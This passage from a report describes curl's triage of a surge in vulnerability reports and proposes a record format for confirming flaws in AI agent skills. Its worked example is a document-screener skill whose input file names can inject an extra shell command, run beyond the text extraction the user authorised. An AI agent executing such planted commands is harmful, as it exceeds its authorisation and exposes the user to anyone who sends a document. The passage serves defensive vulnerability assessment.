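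The new reports were much better, but they still overwhelmed the team. In April 2026, the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16 per cent. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. Better automatic evidence had reduced the number of false claims but increased the work for people, because an accurate report can take hours or days to assess, while a fabricated one can be dismissed once someone looks for the function it mentions.

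Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity problems publicly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More serious reports stay private. Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit the flaws. According to his 21 November update, eight reports arrived in the preceding week and the team confirmed none of them as a vulnerability. One week is too short to show that the policy works, but Stenberg also reports that more volunteers are picking up public issues and proposing fixes.

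### What a confirmation record should contain

Curl's public process is a good starting point for recording findings. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that every suspected vulnerability first gets the tag "ASSESS". The maintainers later replace it with "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM", and they reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument. Each confirmed vulnerability also gets an advisory with a description, a CWE category, the affected versions and a link to the original report. Unlike a list of confirmed flaws, the tags show whether a suspected vulnerability is still being assessed or has been ruled out.

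A record for an AI system needs some further entries, because the evidence may come from the thing under suspicion and the result may depend on an agent's permissions. Suppose that a test of document-screener showed that a stranger's file name could add a command. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact item | The hash of the installed files, calculated on the machine where the test ran |
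| Original alert | The shell rule, its version and the line it matched |
| Claim | A document's file name can make the skill run an extra command |
| Evidence | A repeatable, harmless test and the sandbox's process log |
| Source of the evidence | The sandbox, whose log the skill cannot change |
| Purpose and disclosure | The skill has to read documents; nothing in its description mentions running commands from file names |
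| Authorisation | The user approved text extraction only |
| Plausible harm | Anyone who can send the user a document could try it |
| Conditions | The agent has shell access and does not ask before each command |
| Verdict | Confirmed vulnerability, apparently careless and not malicious |
| Labels | Unsafe command execution (CWE-78) |
| Reviewers | Two people, their first verdicts, and whether they had seen the scanner's verdict |
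| Still unknown | Whether anyone has used the flaw |
| Reasons to reopen | A new version, or a repeat of the test that fails |

The record should include the reviewers' first verdicts even when they later agree, because those verdicts show how hard the case was. It should open with a short summary. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and asks reporters to start with a brief explanation in their own words. The two-sentence limit in Canale's format would suit a human reviewer just as well.
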